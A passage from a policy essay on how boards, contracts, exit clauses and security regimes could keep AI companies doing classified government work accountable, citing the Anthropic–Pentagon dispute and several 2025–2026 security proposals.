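But access granted in this way depends entirely on the agency. The agency could choose the most agreeable trustee, show that person only part of the program and end the briefings after a difficult question. The other trustees would have to decide how much weight to give a colleague's unexplained warning. A written agreement would help by letting the trust choose its own representative, subject only to an ordinary clearance.

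### Unclassified summaries

The easiest remedy is to give the full board a regular summary. It can cover any concerns the cleared reviewers have, requests that fell outside the company's usage policy, and any exceptions the company granted.

An honest summary and a misleading one can look the same. If the chief executive in the surveillance example wrote "no policy exceptions this quarter," the other eight directors could not tell whether this was true. A cleared independent director or outside lawyer should sign the summary and be able to add a separate warning. Even then, an agency can classify the one fact that would alarm the board, so any refusal to answer should be recorded.

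### Usage limits and the right to refuse

Contract terms can protect people who know nothing about a classified operation. If a contract forbids domestic surveillance, an engineer asked to do it can refuse without arguing about ethics. The limit is useful only if someone with access can detect a violation, and a secret amendment could remove it. A company could reduce that risk by requiring two cleared independent directors to approve any change to the limits.

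Such limits can be expensive. Anthropic says that being designated a supply chain risk during its dispute with the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars in business. Defense News reports that the appeals court in Washington rejected the company's claim of retaliation. But Judge Lin in California, ruling on the parallel designation, wrote that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A company that wants to keep its limits cannot yet be sure which view will prevail.

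The clearance rules don't require a company to bid for classified work, but other laws might. The Cairo Review predicts that if a company refuses, officials will consider export controls, security classification and priority powers like those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

An AI company can refuse a federal contract more easily than it can leave one, because these contracts normally let the government end the work for its own convenience but give the supplier no equivalent right. The company should therefore negotiate an exit clause that applies if it loses the ability to monitor use or if the customer breaks an agreed limit. The clause should also cover copies of the model already on government servers, because otherwise the agency could keep using them after the company had left.

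A company's refusal also has less effect when other suppliers are willing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies, so that no single developer has too much power over the armed forces. This is sensible protection against a disloyal supplier, but it also lets an agency replace a supplier that objects, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Proposals for military-style security

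Some proposals would extend strict security to the development of powerful AI, whether or not the military is the customer. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government should treat the developers' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The proposals differ greatly in how many people could still object to a company's actions.

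| Proposal | Main measures | Likely effect on who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold's highest risk tier | Clearances, government-audited data centers, and models treated as state secrets | Far fewer employees, directors and outside researchers |
| Government-enforced security standards | Inspections, audits, penalties and whistleblower protections | Little change in who has access; employees who object are safer |
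| Security approval for federal suppliers | Outside audits and incident reports | Little change |
| Industry certification | Outside audits and a public register | Little change, though customers learn who failed |
| Government examiners inside companies | Published hazard levels and continuous review | More people, if the examiners can act on what they find |

Arnold would leave low-risk models largely unregulated and reserve the strictest rules for models with abilities such as strategic planning. Those rules would drastically change who could see such models. The two non-citizen directors of the example company can now study its ordinary model in detail, but they could lose access to the company's main product if the model became a state secret. Foreign employees who had helped build it could also lose access, and uncleared Americans would have to wait for clearances. Arnold, who has written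 books on excessive government secrecy, recognizes the value of transparency but thinks it cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service. His proposal does not specify who would check the smaller group that still had access.

Stronger security doesn't require state secrecy. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven existing security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The three middle rows of the table come from their report, which also describes a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation, including access to government vetting programs. They rate government-enforced standards as the most secure and the most burdensome. Of their three compliance regimes, only this one lists whistleblower protections among its checks, so it may also be the safest for an employee who objects.

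*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants, and would publish the hazard levels that determine which safeguards a model needs. Publication matters because a company cannot easily contest a standard it has not read. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing models mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Conner adds that it is unclear whether developers covered by the framework may share their models with foreign governments. If not, foreign testing institutes could no longer give a second opinion.

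DCSA's inspectors mostly do not check how people use a model. Examiners could check this as well as who can steal it. To do so on classified networks, they would need clearances, access to the logs and a way to report abuse to Congress. A separate agency would be a better employer than the Pentagon, because examiners employed by the Pentagon would depend on the largest AI buyer for both their jobs and their clearances.
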